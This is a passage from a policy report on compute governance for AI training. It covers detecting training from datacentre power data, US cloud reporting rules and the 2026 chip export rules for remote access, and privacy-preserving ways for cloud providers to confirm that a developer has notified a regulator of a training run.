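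In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tried to detect training with one power meter for a whole facility. During training, chips alternate about once per second between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power. This rhythm drifts as chips slow down or heat up, so the researchers used a method that tracks it over time. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1 percent of samples that contained no such run.

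This result comes entirely from simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of their simulation on published measurements, but they built the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against real recordings. Their method also can't determine a run's size, so it can't show whether the run has crossed a compute threshold.

All three studies also tested attempts to disguise training. Some made detection much less reliable, but they usually slowed the training or required extra computing.

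### Why different jobs look alike

Reinforcement learning is the hardest kind of training for a provider to recognize. The model produces answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Producing the answers is inference, so for much of the run the chips may be doing the same kind of work as chips that serve a chatbot, but without the stream of replies to outside users. Rahman and Tajdari don't list reinforcement learning among their test categories, so their error rates are of little use for judging this case.

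A cloud provider could also mistake other workloads for training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that running a model over a huge batch of test questions may produce the same rhythm as training, because it puts the chips through synchronised passes. A group of servers that only processes users' prompts may also produce this rhythm under steady load.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the signatures of training and inference may become harder to tell apart as the two become more alike in design, and that the distinction is unlikely to remain a reliable basis for regulation.

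Even a classifier that perfectly separated training from inference wouldn't produce the compute total required under EU law, because that total includes the inference used to generate private synthetic data and excludes the training of separate reward models.

### What a false alarm costs

Even with an error rate of 3 percent, a large share of alarms could be false, because most customers with large clusters may not be training anything that needs a notification. Suppose a provider has 200 such customers and ten of them are training. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier would flag all ten, along with about six of the other 190, so more than a third of the alarms would be false. In the researchers' own data, under 3 percent of alarms were false, but training made up over 60 percent of the runs.

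Watching for longer makes detection more accurate if the errors are random. If one in a hundred five-minute samples gave a false alarm, a data centre doing no large-scale training would set off nearly three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined each day's samples, after which only 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run raised an alarm. Combining samples doesn't help a customer whose legitimate work always looks like training.

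The damage from a false alarm depends on how the provider responds. Asking the customer to explain takes some staff time. Reporting the customer to a government exposes a company that did nothing wrong, which is why Heim and colleagues think that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high. Suspending the customer is worse. At the 2023 price of $5 per chip-hour, 25,000 idle H100s cost $3 million a day, and if they were running a chatbot, its users lose the service.

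### Asking before handing over the chips

A provider can avoid much of this difficulty by asking about the run when the customer places its order. The order specifies the number and type of chips, how they should be connected and how long the customer wants them, so the provider can estimate the compute before anything runs. An order for 10,000 linked H100s for 30 days comes to 7.2 million chip-hours, which is just over 10^25 operations at 40 percent utilisation. The provider can then ask whether the customer plans a run that it must notify to a government and, if so, request the receipt.

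A mistaken question does little harm at this stage, because a customer that wants the chips for a chatbot can explain that. The provider also has more leverage, because the customer still needs the hardware. Once a run is under way, a developer that loses access may be able to move its partly trained model to another provider and continue.

Heim and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The provider would list the hardware it offers that could train a frontier model, check the identity of anyone who wants it, and ask them to declare what they will use it for. It would then use a classifier to test the declarations, and look more closely when the result was uncertain. An alarm would lead to a follow-up inquiry instead of an automatic report.

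For customers who don't fix their usage in advance, Heim and Egan propose warnings as chip-hours accumulate, for example at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. With a threshold of 10^25 operations and H100s running at 40 percent utilisation, those warnings would come at about 3.5 million and 5.6 million chip-hours.

An early check still depends on customers saying honestly what the chips are for, and one provider's orders don't include chips that the customer rents elsewhere. As chips get faster, providers will also have to ask more customers. At Nvidia's 4-bit figure for Rubin, about 280 chips could perform 10^25 operations in a month at 40 percent utilisation. In 2023, customers usually had to negotiate only for more than 512 chips, so an order for 280 might go through without anyone at the provider discussing it with the customer.

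Under a long contract, such as a three-year cluster reservation, a developer can start several training runs without placing a new order. The provider would therefore have to repeat its question at intervals or require the customer to declare each new run.

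## What has Washington asked cloud companies to report about foreign customers?

In January 2024, U.S. officials proposed that cloud providers identify foreign customers who rent American computing power and report their large training runs to the Department of Commerce. The proposal appears never to have become final. In November 2026, officials adopted export controls that require some data centres abroad to get a licence before supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese and certain other companies. Neither measure requires a provider to check whether its customer has notified a government of a training run.

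### Identifying the customer

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed rules to carry out executive orders from two presidents. Trump's Executive Order 13984, issued on 19 January 2021, told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Hackers were renting American servers, using them to attack American targets and moving on before investigators could trace them. Biden's Executive Order 14110 added the requirement to report on AI training.

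Each U.S. provider would have had to run a customer identification programme. The provider would collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, then work out which customers were foreign and verify their identities. If a customer was a company, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners, meaning any individual who owned at least 25 percent of it or substantially controlled it. The provider would keep its records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account, and tell Commerce each year how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer.

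The Commerce Department largely let providers choose how to verify customers' identities. It also decided against requiring national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

A confirmation scheme would need some of the same groundwork. A provider can't match a receipt to a customer whose identity it hasn't established.

### Reporting the training run

A separate provision, section 7.308, would require a provider to file a report when it knew of a transaction by or for a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Commerce planned to publish technical conditions, possibly including a compute threshold, and any model that met them would count, so providers would not have to judge a model's capabilities themselves. Until then, Biden's order set a default of 10^26 operations on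 a very large cluster.

"Knowledge" had a broad meaning, similar to the one in U.S. export law. It included awareness that something was highly probable, and officials could infer knowledge if a provider had deliberately avoided finding out. The provision did not separately require providers to inspect customers' workloads, but a provider with an order for tens of thousands of linked chips could hardly have claimed ignorance.

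The proposal gave four examples of transactions that a provider would have to report:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on a U.S. provider's machines.
- A U.S. company invests in a foreign company, partly in the form of cloud credits, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model.
- A U.S. company is training a smaller model for a foreign client, but changes during training give it reason to believe that the model will qualify after all.
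- A U.S. company trains a qualifying model for a foreign client on machines that it keeps in somebody else's building. The company doing the training has to report it, not the owner of the building.

The provider had 15 calendar days to report, counted from the transaction or from when the provider learned of the transaction. In the earlier illustration, the developer signed its cloud contract in January and notified its own government in February. If it had signed on 10 January, its provider's report would have been due in Washington by 25 January, so the U.S. government would have learned of the run before the developer's own government did.

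### What the report would have contained

The requested details included the customer's name and ultimate owners, the places the training request came from, credit card or account numbers, any cryptocurrency wallet, and the internet addresses used to manage the account, with the date and time of each use.

For the training run, the provider would have reported:

- the estimated number of operations
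- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including the model of chip
- the customer's policies for protecting the finished model's weights
- any security breach in the past four years that had given someone unauthorised access to model weights or source code

A provider could have taken most of the information for the first three items from the customer's order, but would have had to ask the customer about the other two. The U.S. government would therefore have received commercially sensitive details, such as the compute and the dates, from a foreign developer's supplier. Commerce could also have asked follow-up questions about risks to U.S. national security, and the provider would have had another 15 days to answer.

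Providers did not have to report whether the developer had notified its own government. A provider could therefore have filed a complete and accurate report on a training run that the developer was illegally hiding from its home regulator, without anyone at the provider or in Washington noticing.

### Resellers and special measures

Foreign resellers would also have had to identify their customers. A reseller that learned of a qualifying training run would have had to report it to the U.S. provider within 15 days, and the provider would have had to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. This would have partly solved the problem of provider files that name only the reseller.

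The provider would also have to check that its resellers complied. If it found signs that a reseller had failed to report, it would have to ask for written confirmation and evidence that the reseller was complying or had fixed the problem. If the reseller still didn't comply, the provider would have to suspend service to it. This is the part of the proposal closest to the confirmation described earlier, but the provider would be confirming that a reseller had followed American reporting rules, not that a developer had notified a government.

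Commerce could also have imposed "special measures", or bans and conditions on cloud accounts. These could have applied to a particular foreign person, or to customers in a country where many people used American cloud services for cyberattacks. Commerce would first have had to consult other departments and publish its reasons. Providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, and a measure would have expired after a year unless Commerce renewed it. The grounds had to involve malicious cyber activity, so failing to notify a government of a training run would not have been enough.

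### What happened to the proposal

Commerce took comments until 29 April 2024, and there is no sign that it issued a final rule. When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, he removed the instruction to collect training reports and to extend the identity checks to foreign resellers. The revocation didn't affect his separate 2021 order, so Commerce may still be able to require U.S. providers to check customers' identities without a new law. Reviving the training reports would probably require a new presidential order.

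### The case for reporting to Washington

Egan and Heim made a detailed case for this kind of oversight in October 2023, shortly before Biden's order. They argued that the cloud allows finer control than chip exports do. A government has little control over a chip after approving its sale, whereas a cloud provider can measure a customer's computing use and cut it off at any time. The government could let a foreign company rent a modest number of chips and step in only when the company approached frontier scale.

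They also wanted to give officials early warning of sudden advances in AI and to close a gap in export controls that let a company rent chips it wasn't allowed to buy. They recommended adjusting the compute threshold as the technology changed, so that ordinary customers stayed outside the scheme. Belfield has also proposed that U.S. companies notify Washington of large cloud jobs for foreign customers.

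Reporting has a clear advantage over confirmation when no law requires the developer to give notice. A provider's report to Commerce would still tell at least one government that the run existed, while checking for a receipt would show only that none was due.

The 2024 proposal treated all foreign customers alike. A French laboratory that had told the European Commission everything the law required would have appeared in the same US government files as a company with a record of cyberattacks. Egan and Heim's high-risk profile could have distinguished between them.

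### What industry objected to

Commerce had asked for comments on the identity checks in September 2021, before the plan included training reports. It received 21, which its Bureau of Industry and Security summarised in the 2024 proposal. Some were hostile, but many supported record-keeping duties across a broad range of services, and some opposed any exemptions, arguing that these would weaken the scheme.

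Some commenters thought identity checks would fail because skilled attackers would get round them. This objection is serious when the customer is a hacker who needs a few servers for a week, but weaker for frontier training, which requires a far larger and more conspicuous order. A shell company could still hide the real owner, which is why the proposal covered beneficial owners.

Most commenters expected the rules to be a burden, and many worried about the cost. Commerce responded by letting each provider design its own programme and by offering exemptions from the identity rules to providers with good measures against abuse. Exempt providers would still have had to report training runs, but this would probably have been less of a burden than the identity checks, since very few customers train at that scale.

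Other commenters warned that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign cloud companies. Commerce answered only that it had tried to keep costs down. The warning is plausible, even though the commenters had a commercial interest in making it. If a customer left, the American provider could no longer see its training run. A confirmation check might alarm customers less, because their provider wouldn't have to describe their plans to Washington, but a developer hiding a run would still have a reason to leave.

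Commenters who objected to the rule's extraterritorial reach argued that Trump's 2021 order did not cover foreign subsidiaries, and Commerce agreed to leave them out of its definition of a U.S. provider. As a result, a customer that signed with an American company's Irish subsidiary might have gone unreported, unless the subsidiary counted as a reseller of its parent's service.

Commenters also asked Commerce to respect European and Californian privacy law. Commerce replied briefly that the information was either unprotected or exempt. This leaves open what limits foreign law places on naming a customer.

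### From cloud reports to chip licences

The gap between buying chips and renting them, which Egan and Heim described, grew after 2023. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as companies built data centres there to serve customers in China.

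A rule for U.S. cloud providers couldn't reach many of these customers, because a Malaysian data centre company doesn't count as a U.S. provider unless it resells an American provider's service. But the chips were still subject to U.S. export law, so the 2026 rules put the duties on the people who ship or hold them.

The January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), is mainly about direct sales to China. It covers chips below set limits on processing power and memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The bureau previously presumed it would refuse applications to sell these chips to China or Macau, but it now reviews them case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions.

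One of the rule's conditions concerns know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. The rule also covers lists of remote end users, the people or companies that use the chips over a network. Such a list could help a confirmation scheme work out which companies might be training on a cluster, but it wouldn't identify training runs or show whether a company had notified a government of any.

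In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed licences for advanced chips meant for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. The guidance did not settle the status of rented chips.

### Section 744.24

The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with rental directly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it took effect on publication on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it is already binding while the bureau takes comments until 19 January 2027.

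Its main provision for data centres is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips or servers are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing (about 760 H100 chips) to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a U.S. arms embargo, such as China, Iran or North Korea.

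The limit is less than half of what companies could have exported without a licence, as a low-volume order, under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The November rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's capacity among data centres that share resources and workloads over a network. The rule doesn't make clear whether an operator must also add together the capacity it gives to separate restricted customers, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out. For example, an operator with two unrelated Chinese customers, each using 500 H100s, is below the limit if it counts them separately but above it if it counts them together.

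Section 744.24 also covers a change of use. If a data centre lawfully imports chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, the bureau treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. Whoever holds the equipment must obtain the licence, even if they had no part in importing it. A confirmation rule would need a similar provision for new training runs under long contracts.

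An older provision, section 744.23, may apply below the 12 million limit in section 744.24. It requires a licence to export advanced chips "for" a restricted company. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau now interprets "for" to cover a company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. Suppose a Chinese company rents 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a small data centre. It is using more than half of the capacity, even though it is below the 12 million limit. If it instead rented 1,000 of the 100,000 H100s in a large data centre, it would exceed that limit while using only 1% of the capacity.

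The bureau maintains that section 744.23 has always meant this, and it has told companies in violation to report themselves. The *National Law Review* article mocks the claim, pointing out that the 2023 rule did not expressly cover computing sold as a service, so companies that thought they were renting out chips lawfully may now learn they were breaking the rules.

### Customers' customers

An operator may also have to consider companies other than the one that signs the contract. The bureau explains in the rule's introduction that the restriction covers a customer that is not itself restricted if it is training models for a restricted company, taking part in such training, or providing models to a restricted company.

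The third case could affect many developers. For example, if a developer in an allied country trains a model on 60,000 H100s in Malaysia and then provides it to a Chinese retailer, the data centre operator may now need to know about that sale, even though the retailer never rented any chips. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to need new contract terms with their customers, and those customers to need new terms with their own customers.

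These questions concern the training run more directly than an identity check, because the operator may have to find out who a model is for. The operator still doesn't have to ask whether the developer has notified a government.

Suppliers have to find out how a data centre checks its customers, and whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier has to resolve the problem before going ahead.

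Providers usually benefit from not asking, but this presumption puts them at a disadvantage if they don't ask. A confirmation rule could use the same approach. If a customer produced no receipt, the provider would have to treat the training run as not notified until the customer explained. The customer would need a way to show that it wasn't required to notify the government.

### Who has to get a licence or file a report?

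In the table, "large-scale access" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing for restricted companies.

| Who | In what situation | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of advanced chips or servers | It knows that a data centre abroad provides or will provide large-scale access | A licence before the transaction |
| Operator of a data centre abroad, including a U.S. company | It starts to provide large-scale access with chips it already holds | A licence before the change of use |
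| Operator already providing such access when the rule took effect | It wants to continue | A licence by 17 February 2027 |
| Supplier using the exclusion for recommender systems | The data centre's computing for restricted companies serves only to rank or suggest products, services or content | A report to the bureau on the arrangement |
| Supplier to a U.S.-headquartered company in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | It uses the exclusion from the licence requirement for those countries | A monthly report to the bureau |

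Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that operators must have the licence by the February date, so a pending application is not enough. The provision covers data centres that already supply a "significant" volume of computing, but the rule doesn't define "significant". WilmerHale thinks the bureau probably means the 12 million limit.

The monthly reports cover shipments, not cloud customers. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to the five countries in the table because the bureau sees a higher risk there that chips will be diverted. (Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, but the bureau's summary lists only the five.) A supplier doesn't need this licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, as long as the supplier reports its shipments each month.

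According to National Law Review, these reports are due on the first business day of the following month. They list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product and its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the recipients must report, but Morrison Foerster and WilmerHale say the supplier must. An American cloud company that ships chips to its own data centre in Malaysia could be both supplier and recipient.

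The bureau would learn from this routine disclosure that a U.S. company had received 10,000 chips in Malaysia, but the disclosure would not have to include anything about a training run.

### Does the rule reach data centres inside the United States?

Section 744.24 appears not to cover data centres in the United States. It applies to exports from the United States, reexports between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country, and the bureau's summary refers to "overseas data centers". Some lawyers describe the control as applying to a data centre "anywhere in the world", which could suggest a wider reach, but a chip sold in Texas for use there has not been exported.

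A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the licence requirement that would apply in Malaysia, though sanctions or other controls might still forbid the deal. The 2024 proposal would have required the cloud provider to report the Texas rental if the rental could have led to a large enough training run. No equivalent reporting duty appears to have replaced it, so cloud providers still have less to report about computing in the United States than about computing abroad.

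WilmerHale find no exception for foreign data centres that U.S. companies operate, so an American provider's site in Malaysia needs a licence on the same terms as a local competitor's. The separate exclusion for U.S.-headquartered companies helps them receive chips in the five listed countries, but it doesn't let them provide large-scale access to restricted companies.

### Is the bureau allowed to do this?

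The bureau's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which deals with exports of goods, software and technology. For years the bureau told cloud companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, because the customer received no chip, software or technology. The November rule is a large exception to that advice. It also applies to foreign companies that provide computing capacity abroad to other foreign companies, so it is more open to complaints about extraterritorial reach than the 2024 proposal.

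The bureau argues that it is regulating how people use American chips, over which it has long claimed authority even after export. This argument justifies requiring a licence for a shipment better than it justifies requiring one to keep serving an existing customer. WilmerHale concludes it is unclear whether the statute supports every part of the rule.

The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of this doubt by authorising the government to restrict foreign adversaries' cloud access to controlled technology. The bureau had supported the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the extra authority. The bill has some support in both parties but had not become law by 18 November 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

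## How can a provider confirm a notification without revealing the run?

A cloud provider could help confirm that a customer has notified its own government of a training run, although no American rule requires the provider to do so. There are at least four ways to do this. The customer could bring a receipt from the receiving authority, the authority could ask the provider about a named company, the provider and the authority could compare encrypted lists, or an independent auditor could inspect the provider's files.

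No government appears to use these methods for training runs, so the designs in this section are illustrative. Two of them have precedents in other fields. American exporters give their carriers proof of having filed with the government, and American banks answer government requests about named suspects.

### What the provider should not learn

The contents of a notification, such as training dates and planned compute, need to stay hidden from cloud providers because many providers compete with their customers or have close ties to companies that do. Belfield points out that developers may worry that a rival would change its own plans to release first. In early 2024 Heim and colleagues noted OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's links with Amazon and Google. Competition authorities in the United States and the United Kingdom were already examining such relationships. If developers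 sent their notices through their cloud providers, some would be revealing their plans to a competitor's main backer.

Belfield suggests that competitors ease competition-law concerns by sharing only what is necessary, or by going through a third party or a government process. Using a government receipt that leaves out the contents of the notice would do both.

The provider already knows how many chips it is renting out and for how long, so a receipt can safely repeat those details. It should not include the planned number of operations. In the running example, the developer rents 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days, or 129.6 million chip-hours, for a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations. If the provider also knew the number of operations, it could calculate that each chip averages about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly 34 percent of peak speed, and so learn how efficiently a competitor trains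 its models.

Even a receipt without that figure reveals that the customer is planning a training run large enough to require notification. The provider might have guessed this from the order, but the receipt confirms it. A provider that builds its own models could have a separate compliance team check receipts and bar that team from discussing them with its model developers.

### A receipt from the customer

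The receipt design works as follows:

1. The developer files its full notice with the receiving authority, in confidence.
2. The authority checks that the notice is complete and issues a receipt with a digital signature. It creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can verify that the authority signed the receipt and that nobody has changed it since.
3. The developer gives the receipt to the cloud provider with its order.
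4. The provider verifies the signature, compares the receipt with the order and records the receipt as used.
5. If everything matches, the provider allocates the chips. It keeps the receipt on file and sends nothing to any government.

The receipt needs several fields, because leaving any of them out would give a dishonest developer a way around the check.

| Field | In the running example | What a developer could do without it |
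|---|---|---|
| Customer | The developer's legal name and company registration number | Use another company's receipt |
| Provider | The U.S. cloud company | Show one receipt to two providers and rent 60,000 chips from each |
| Capacity | 60,000 H100 chips, up to 129.6 million chip-hours | Notify a small run and rent enough chips for a large one |
| Dates | 1 March to 29 May | Use the receipt again for next year's run |
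| Receipt number | A random number that the authority issues only once | Use one receipt for two orders with the same provider |
| Signature | The authority's | Forge a receipt or alter a real one |

In the example, the developer files its notice in February and receives a receipt with these details. The provider compares the receipt with the order, finds that they match and hands over the chips on 1 March. If the developer had given notice of a run half the size, its receipt would cover only 30,000 chips, and the provider would notice the difference before allocating any chips.

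If training falls behind schedule and the developer wants the chips for another 30 days, the extra 43.2 million chip-hours would bring the total to a third more than the receipt allows. The developer would have to update its notice and bring a new receipt. The authority could avoid some of this paperwork by allowing a margin, as the EU does when it accepts compute estimates accurate to within 30 percent.

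An authority may also need to cancel a receipt, for example after discovering that a notice was false. If the provider had to ask the authority whether each receipt was still valid, the authority would learn when the customer placed its order. The authority could instead publish the numbers of all cancelled receipts, so that providers could download the whole list and check it themselves.

The field for the provider's name requires the developer to tell the authority which cloud company it uses, which the European Commission's guidelines don't ask for. The developer could keep the name hidden by using a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a fixed-length code and is impractical to reverse. It would add a long random number to the provider's name before hashing, because otherwise the authority could hash the names of the few large cloud companies and see which one matched. The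 authority would sign the resulting code, and the developer would give the random number to the provider, which could repeat the calculation to confirm that the receipt was meant for it.

Buying through a reseller adds another check. The receipt would still name the developer, and the reseller would have to pass it on to the cloud provider, which has the records of chip use.

The receipt's main weakness is that it relies on the provider to ask for it. The provider earns money from the rental, and under this design nobody else sees whether it checked. The design also needs a procedure for customers with a good reason for not having a receipt, such as developers that no notification law covers. American export rules have a procedure for this.

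### Proof of filing for exports

An American exporter usually has to file details of a shipment with the government before the goods leave. The filing, called Electronic Export Information, includes the value of the goods and their destination. The government's Automated Export System sends the exporter or its agent an Internal Transaction Number (ITN) if it accepts the filing, or a rejection message if it doesn't.

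The exporter then gives the ITN to the carrier. Under *Export Control*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), the carrier must usually have the number 24 hours before loading a ship, two hours before a plane's scheduled departure or one hour before a truck reaches the border. It "may not load cargo" without either the number or a statement of why the shipment is exempt.

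The carrier doesn't need to see the filing because the ITN shows that it exists without revealing its contents. eCFR's *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* bars exporters from disclosing the official filing to private companies or foreign governments for purposes outside the rules.

This also works across borders. After a rise in requests from foreign governments for copies of these filings, the Census Bureau's *Disclosure of Electronic Export Information (EEI) to Foreign Entities and Foreign Governments* (October 2022) told exporters that they couldn't provide the copies but could provide the ITN instead. This is a close precedent for confirming a foreign developer's notification, although here a foreign government receives proof of an American filing, whereas the cloud provider would receive proof of a foreign one.

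The export rules contain several other features that a receipt scheme could borrow:

- **Proof of acceptance.** The government used to accept an "External Transaction Number" as proof of filing as well. Under the rule in the Federal Register's *Foreign Trade Regulations* (2008), it accepts only the ITN, which confirms that the system has accepted the shipment information. A training receipt should likewise show that the authority accepted the notice, and not merely that the developer sent something.
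- **Exemptions.** An exporter that doesn't have to file gives the carrier a statement citing the provision that exempts the shipment. A cloud customer could sign a similar statement, for example that it won't place the model on the EU market. The provider couldn't verify this at the time, but an auditor could later check whether the developer had released the model there.
- **Late filing.** Approved exporters may file after the goods have left, using a different citation. Agencies can refuse this privilege to companies with a record of breaking export rules. A cloud provider could similarly let a reliable developer start training without a receipt and bring one by a fixed date. European developers would need this option, since their notice can fall due after training has begun.
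- **System failures.** If the filing system is down, exporters can use a special citation in place of the ITN. A provider would need something similar so that a fault at the receiving authority didn't leave thousands of chips idle.

The comparison no longer holds once the carrier has the number. Under eCFR's *General Requirements*, the carrier must write the citation on its manifest when required and present it to customs. Under eCFR's *Manifest requirements*, even carriers allowed to file incomplete manifests must show the proof of filing on request. Customs can therefore catch an exporter that made up a number or a carrier that didn't ask for one.

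The cloud provider would send nothing to the government, which protects its customers but removes the second check. The digital signature partly makes up for this by letting the provider detect a forged receipt itself, but it doesn't help if the provider never asks for a receipt.

The export system also belongs to one government, which issues the number and can penalise a carrier that ignores the rules. A foreign authority could issue a receipt but might have no power to make an American provider check it. The duty to check would have to come from U.S. law, a foreign law that applied to the provider, or the provider's own contracts.

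### Asking about a named company

An authority that suspects a developer of failing to notify the government of a run could ask cloud providers about that developer. Heim and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, which they compare to selective tax audits. In it, regulators with credible evidence that someone has trained a sophisticated model ask providers to help verify compliance.

To keep the answer as narrow as possible, a query could work like this:

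1. The authority records its reasons for suspecting a company, and a court or independent official approves the query.
2. The authority sends the provider the company's name and a standard question, such as whether the company used more than 70 million H100-hours in the past six months. (At 40 percent of peak speed, this is about 10^26 operations.)
3. The provider searches its records and answers "match" or "no match".
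4. If there is a match, the authority looks for a notice from the company. If it finds none, it asks the company for an explanation.

The authority learns from a match that a particular company rented a large amount of computing from a particular provider. This is more than it would learn under the receipt design, though the query affects only companies under suspicion. The provider learns which of its customers the authority suspects, which could harm those customers if the provider competes with them.

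Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the authority keeps asking. Suppose it knows only that a company used somewhere between zero and 200 million chip-hours. It could ask whether the figure was above 100 million, then above 50 or 150 million depending on the answer, halving the range each time. After ten questions it would know the figure to within about 200,000 chip-hours. The rules would therefore need to fix the threshold in the question and limit how often the authority could ask about the same company.

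Cryptography could hide the suspect's name from the provider. *Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) describes a simple protocol for two parties that each hold one number. Here the authority would hold x, which stands for the suspected company, and the provider would hold y, which stands for a customer. The authority encrypts x in a way that lets the provider calculate with it without decrypting it. The provider subtracts y, multiplies the result by a random number r, and sends it back. The authority decrypts the answer:

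answer = r × (x − y)

If the companies are the same, the answer is zero. Otherwise it is a random-looking number, from which the authority learns nothing about the customer. A provider with 40 large customers could do this once for each and shuffle the answers.

If the name is hidden, the provider can no longer tell whether the authority is asking about the company it had permission to ask about, so the court or official who approved the query would also have to sign the encrypted name.

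### How American banks answer

American banks already answer queries about named suspects under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 counter-terrorism law. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the U.S. Treasury, runs the scheme.

An investigating agency must certify to FinCEN that it reasonably suspects, based on credible evidence, a person or company of terrorism or money laundering. FinCEN adds the name to a list on a secure website and notifies banks every two weeks. The banks search for accounts the suspect held in the past 12 months and for certain transactions in the past six months. According to FinCEN (2025), banks have two weeks to report a match, and FinCEN instructs them not to reply if they find nothing. FinCEN had processed 8,125 requests by September 2025, and about nine in ten concerned money laundering.

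eCFR's *Information sharing between government agencies and financial institutions* contains safeguards that would suit cloud queries. A bank can't tell the customer about the request. It can use the information only to answer FinCEN, to decide whether to do business with the suspect, or to comply with related rules. It doesn't have to close the account. FinCEN also treats a match only as a lead, so investigators need a subpoena or another legal process to get documents from the bank.

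But the scheme reveals more than whether there is a match. A bank that finds one must report the suspect's name, any account numbers, and identifying details such as an address or tax number. A confirm-only version for cloud providers would have to leave out all these details.

Silence is also ambiguous, because a bank that hasn't searched looks the same as one that found nothing. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance from a council of U.S. bank regulators, says that banks that missed requests during the previous 12 months must obtain them and run the searches. A cloud scheme could reduce this problem by requiring providers to answer every request, even when they find no match.

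The larger difference is that FinCEN starts with a suspect. An authority looking for unnotified training runs may not have one, since a developer that trains in secret gives it no reason to ask about that developer. Queries are more useful after something else has drawn attention to a company, such as a whistleblower or the release of a powerful model whose training run was never notified.

Foreign customers raise further difficulties. Requests from European investigators go through FinCEN, so if a cloud scheme were built the same way, a U.S. agency would learn of every foreign developer under suspicion. FinCEN also accepts foreign requests only from agencies that can investigate crimes, which would probably exclude a regulator like the EU's AI Office. According to the Federal Reserve, banks can't share the lists of suspects with their foreign offices or affiliates unless the request allows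 it. A cloud provider under the same restriction might miss a customer that had signed with the provider's Irish subsidiary.

### Comparing two lists in secret

An authority can compare all its notifications with a provider's list of large customers without first suspecting a particular one. A technique called private set intersection lets the two sides do this without showing each other their lists. In the basic version, at least one side learns which entries appear on both lists. *DP-PSI* (2022) notes that this protects the entries that don't match but not those that do. A version that reveals only the number of matches suits a confirm-only check better.

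Suppose a provider has 40 customers with training runs large enough to notify, and 38 of them have done so. Each side has a secret number, its key, and they compare their lists as follows:

1. Both sides write their entries in the same format, such as a company registration number, and use the same hash function to turn each entry into a number.
2. The provider masks its 40 numbers with its key and sends them to the authority.
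3. The authority masks them again with its own key, shuffles them and sends them back.
4. The authority also masks the numbers for its notifications with its key and sends those to the provider.
5. The provider masks the authority's numbers with its own key, so that both lists now carry both masks.
6. The provider counts how many numbers appear on both lists. It finds 38, so two of its customers lack a match.

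This works because the order of masking makes no difference. In a toy version, with numbers far too small to be secure, the provider and the authority each mask a number by raising it to the power of their own key and keeping the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose a company's number is 3, the provider's key is 2 and the authority's key is 5.

- Provider first: 3^2 = 9, and 9^5 leaves a remainder of 8.
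- Authority first: 3^5 leaves a remainder of 13, and 13^2 leaves a remainder of 8.

The company ends up as 8 on both lists. A company whose number was 4 would end up as 6. Real systems use numbers so large that neither side can feasibly work out the other's key.

The provider can't tell which two customers lack a match because the authority shuffled the list in step 3. The authority can't tell either, because it never sees the provider's numbers without the provider's mask. *EsPRESSo* (2011) describes a more careful protocol based on the same idea, in which one side learns only the number of matches and the other gets no result. The provider would then report the count to the authority.

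*Privacy Preservation in Epidemic Data Collection* (2020) notes that many such protocols also reveal the size of each list, or at least an upper limit. The authority would therefore learn that the provider had about 40 customers training at this scale, and the provider would learn roughly how many notices the authority held. If a provider has only one large customer, a count of zero matches shows that this customer has no matching notice.

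### Why guessable names are a problem

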